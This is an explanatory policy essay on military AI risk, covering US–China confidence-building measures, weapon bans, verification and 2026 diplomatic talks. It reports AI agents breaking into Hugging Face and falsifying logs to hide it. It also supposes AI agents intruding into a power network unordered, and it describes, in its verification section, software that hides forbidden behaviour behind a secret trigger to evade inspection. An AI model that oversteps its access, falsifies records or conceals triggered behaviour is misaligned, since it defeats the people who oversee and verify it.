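Each government can manage an ordinary military risk at home through testing, training and legal review. If governments treat military AI as a catastrophic risk, they also need limits that their rivals accept, and they may have to give up some military advantage. Shared limits matter because a country that limits only its own military AI may fall behind.

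If China treated military AI as an ordinary risk, its navy would test the sensors on the uncrewed patrol boat at Second Thomas Shoal, train the boat's supervisors and ask lawyers whether its use complied with the laws of war. The navy would then send the boat to sea and correct any faults that turned up. If China and the United States treated military AI as a catastrophic risk, they would agree beforehand where such boats could go and whether they could fire without an officer's approval. Engineers would also have to show that the chance of a mistaken attack was below a fixed limit. If they couldn't, the boat would stay in port, even if it was better than anything the Americans had.

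The dispute is about applying the stronger treatment to uses that could lead to a great-power war, such as early warning, targeting near nuclear forces and automatic return fire. Few people would want it for software that schedules truck repairs.

### The case for stricter limits

Armed forces usually make equipment safer by learning from its failures, as the US Army could after each of the Patriot accidents in 2003. A nuclear war might leave nobody able to make corrections, so the safety standard for military AI that could lead to one has to be set before the first failure.

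A government that takes this risk also bears only part of the harm. If it rushes a warning system into use, it gets the military benefit, but a famine after a nuclear war could starve people in countries that had no part in the decision. Even a government that carefully weighs the danger to its own citizens will accept more risk than it would if it also weighed the danger to people elsewhere.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West add in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI in defence is not being held to standards that engineers already apply to other dangerous systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They trace those standards to Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr separated measuring a risk, which is a job for experts, from deciding how much risk to accept,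 which in a democracy is a job for the public and its representatives.

For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk in everyday life, and a far lower target for designers. Khlaaf and West give two inconsistent figures for that target, 0.1 and 0.01 deaths per million. In the earlier illustration, AI raised the ten-year chance of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people from 1% to 1.2%. The added risk averages 20,000 expected deaths a year, or about 2.5 per million people worldwide, which is well under Starr's upper limit but at least 25 times his target.

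An average doesn't show how many people could die at once, though, which is what makes the risk catastrophic. The world could absorb 20,000 extra deaths every year much more easily than 100 million at once. Engineers therefore also measure societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people, and a threshold for military AI would need to include it. Such a threshold would be hard to apply to a whole chain of events, because nobody can test how often a president will believe a false alarm. It could work for parts of the chain, such as how often warning software raises false alarms.

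Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and some safety organisations of using fears of an arms race and of "existential" risk to justify faster military adoption, so they do not want more alarm about AI. They also object that these groups have changed the meaning of safety. Engineers call a system safe if it won't harm people or its surroundings, whereas AI developers often mean that a model follows human intentions. A model could pass the developers' tests even if no one has shown how often it would fail in a weapon.

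They are right that strict thresholds don't require the catastrophic label. The Pentagon already has a general safety standard that tells engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the rest. But talk of existential risk can't be the whole explanation for weaker standards. The Trump administration cut the Pentagon's testing office and ordered faster adoption, and Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI.)

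Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good reason not to approve a system merely because it makes fewer mistakes than a person. The comparison is still necessary for judging how much danger AI adds, since a military that rejects a better warning system will continue to rely on the worse one it has.

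### The case against

The most direct drawback of the stronger treatment is therefore delay. After the Minab strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine old intelligence, and a rule that kept them out of use for five years of safety studies could lead to more deaths. Strict limits make more sense for software that can start an attack than for software that can only give people a reason to stop one.

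Limits could also help whichever state ignores them. Suppose a limit on autonomous weapons lowers the ten-year chance of nuclear war by 0.1 percentage points, half of what AI adds in the illustration. But it also weakens the side that obeys it, which makes a conventional attack on that side more likely. If one conventional war in 20 became nuclear, the limit would raise the overall chance of nuclear war if it made conventional war more than two percentage points more likely. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off makes a limit on both sides easier to defend than a limit on one.

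But restraint isn't always a sacrifice. CNAS notes that during the Second World War Germany diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. Germany might have fought better if it had been more sceptical of new technology. Rivals who rush to deploy unreliable AI could make the same mistake.

The remaining objection is that focusing on military AI could take attention from other dangers. Most of the danger of nuclear war would exist without military AI, as would the disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea, and diplomats who spend a summit on AI have less time for these problems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the limited results of the September 2026 US–China summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. But he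 also sees dialogue on AI as useful for building confidence, so the topics need not always compete.

### Rules for encounters between machines

CNAS defines confidence-building measures as steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent unintended conflict, usually through transparency, notification and monitoring. One precedent it cites is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of harassment and occasional collisions between their ships. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of the other navy's formations, signal their manoeuvres and avoid simulating attacks on its ships, but neither navy had to limit its size. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss incidents.

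An Autonomous Incidents Agreement would apply the same method to uncrewed ships and aircraft. In the exchange at sea near Taiwan, the Chinese drone's operator didn't know about the American boat's 10-kilometre line. An agreement could require drones to stay 15 kilometres from the other side's vessels. If a fault carried the drone across the agreed line, it would need another 90 seconds to reach the 10-kilometre line, enough time for a radio warning.

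The agreement could also forbid software from returning fire when the only loss is a machine. This would do more than a distance rule, because it would stop the exchange after the first shot. It would also be harder to enforce, because neither side could check the other's software beforehand. However, a missile launched two seconds after the loss of a drone would be strong evidence that no officer had approved it.

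Such rules have military disadvantages. An enemy who knows how close a drone may come can use the remaining space to spy, and an enemy who knows that a boat won't defend itself can attack it at little risk. Commanders would therefore probably accept the rules only in peacetime and during crises. The rules would be most useful then, since they are meant to keep an accident from starting a war.

The American and Chinese armed forces already hold meetings where they could negotiate an agreement on uncrewed craft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met in November to review their existing rules for encounters in the air and at sea. Earlier that month, a separate group on crisis communication met in Washington. Adding uncrewed craft to the existing rules would be easier than starting a new treaty. But the agreement would not address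 a false intelligence report or an attempt to track missile submarines.

### Telling a rival about an accident

Notification helps if one side's AI does something that the other could mistake for an attack. For example, AI agents built by an American company might break into a Chinese power network without anyone ordering it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate.

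A telephone line alone won't solve this, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The message is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, and if the sender shuts the agents down and shares technical details that help the victim. The government can do this only if it learns of the problem quickly. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

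Real warnings will get lost among trivial ones if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, a government may stay silent about an intrusion that looks harmless to it and alarming to its rival. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would not cover an agent that entered a nuclear command network and did no damage. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders, which suggests that the threshold should depend on what the AI accessed as well as how much harm it did.

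### Banning classes of weapon

A ban is stronger than a rule about behaviour because it removes the weapon before a crisis begins. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A ban on weapons that target people would address the mass drone attack, especially the use of drones for genocide.

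It would have less effect on a war between great powers. The weapons in the exchange at sea attack boats, aircraft and missiles, so they might face only the restrictions. The proposal also leaves out decision-support systems, because a person makes the decision. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo would therefore have been legal under even the strictest version. A separate ban on uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines would fit the nuclear danger better, since it would prevent a malfunctioning craft from carrying off a warhead. Russia, which is developing the Poseidon torpedo, would be hard to persuade.

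States tried to regulate submarines, poison gas, exploding bullets and attacks from the air around the start of the 20th century, and their record offers limited encouragement. CNAS finds that governments often foresaw the danger but wrote rules that didn't suit the weapons as they developed, and that restraint often collapsed in wartime. In 1899, for example, states at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. By the time bombers burned whole cities, the ban had lapsed and the technology was different. A treaty that described today's drones too precisely could become obsolete in the same way.

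Later efforts did better. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles, and seem to have held back on neutron bombs without a treaty. A government could give up those particular weapons while keeping the rest of its arsenal, but giving up AI as a whole would be more like giving up computers.

### Why limits on software are hard to check

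Software is much harder to inspect than a missile. An update that takes minutes could allow a drone to attack without the officer's approval it previously required, and the drone would look the same from the outside. Someone watching it fire cannot see whether a person approved the attack.

Access to the program would be of limited help to inspectors. The behaviour of a machine-learning system comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and a rule such as "never fire first" is not written out anywhere among them, so inspectors would have to test the system. If the software broke the rule in one situation out of 10,000 and inspectors tried 1,000 situations at random, they would have about a 90% chance of seeing no violation. A government that wanted to cheat could make the forbidden behaviour depend on a secret signal, which random tests would almost never include.

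Governments also have a legitimate reason to refuse inspections, since an inspection could teach a rival how to defeat the software. Sharing records of what the system did is less risky, but the records have to be genuine. VOA cites a Reuters report that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If a military system did the same, a government could hand over false records without knowing it.

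Cryptography can solve part of the problem. A sealed device on each boat could compute a short code from the boat's software to confirm that it was the version inspectors had tested. This would expose a secret update, but it would not reveal flaws that the tests had missed, and both sides would have to trust the device.

Limits on things people can see are easier to verify. A captain knows whether the other side's drone kept its distance, and satellites can photograph ships leaving an agreed area. Wreckage can also be evidence, as it was for the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia. If states required every armed drone to carry a radio transmitter, a crashed drone without one would prove a violation, although a drone with one could still have chosen its own target. Rules for encounters at sea are therefore more practical than a general promise of human control, though the promise covers more.

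### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have moved furthest on communication. In September 2026 they discussed AI in trade negotiations for the first time (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel's usefulness depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

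The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by the American account, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement on television the next day, in remarks carried by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He gave a broad version, which covers "any military decisions", and a narrow one, which requires human involvement only in launching a "major military operation". One boat shooting down one drone isn't a major operation, so the exchange at sea could begin without a human involved and still not break the narrow version.

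VOA reports that no written statement from the summit contains the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi in more general terms, as telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement covers more than the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer.

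On the same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration, which appears in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), doesn't mention AI. The dialogue could still be valuable because it would include Russia, the only one of the three countries that hasn't pledged to keep nuclear launches under human control.

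Voluntary agreements among larger groups of states have lost support. The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, launched in 2023, asks states to test their systems, train their users and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it mostly treats military AI as an ordinary risk. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe some of its work to build other countries' expertise as over, and suggest that a separate series of summits on responsible military AI could take on that work.

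About 60 countries endorsed those summits' final documents in 2023 and 2024, but only 35 did so at A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to continue the summits anyway, because those countries started the process and their armed forces need practical advice. Such advice could prevent accidents in many countries, but it can't replace an agreement between the states most able to fight a great-power war.

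The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, came closest to producing binding law. Before the convention's five-yearly review conference in November 2026, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations.

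The conference ended on 21 November, after negotiators argued over a few words until past four in the morning. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not promise to make it binding. A group of government experts will draft the text and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

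Any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Russia's procedural objections had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. Some observers and former military officials now say states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines did this successfully, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three powers could protect civilians in many smaller wars, while leaving the three free to automate their fleets.
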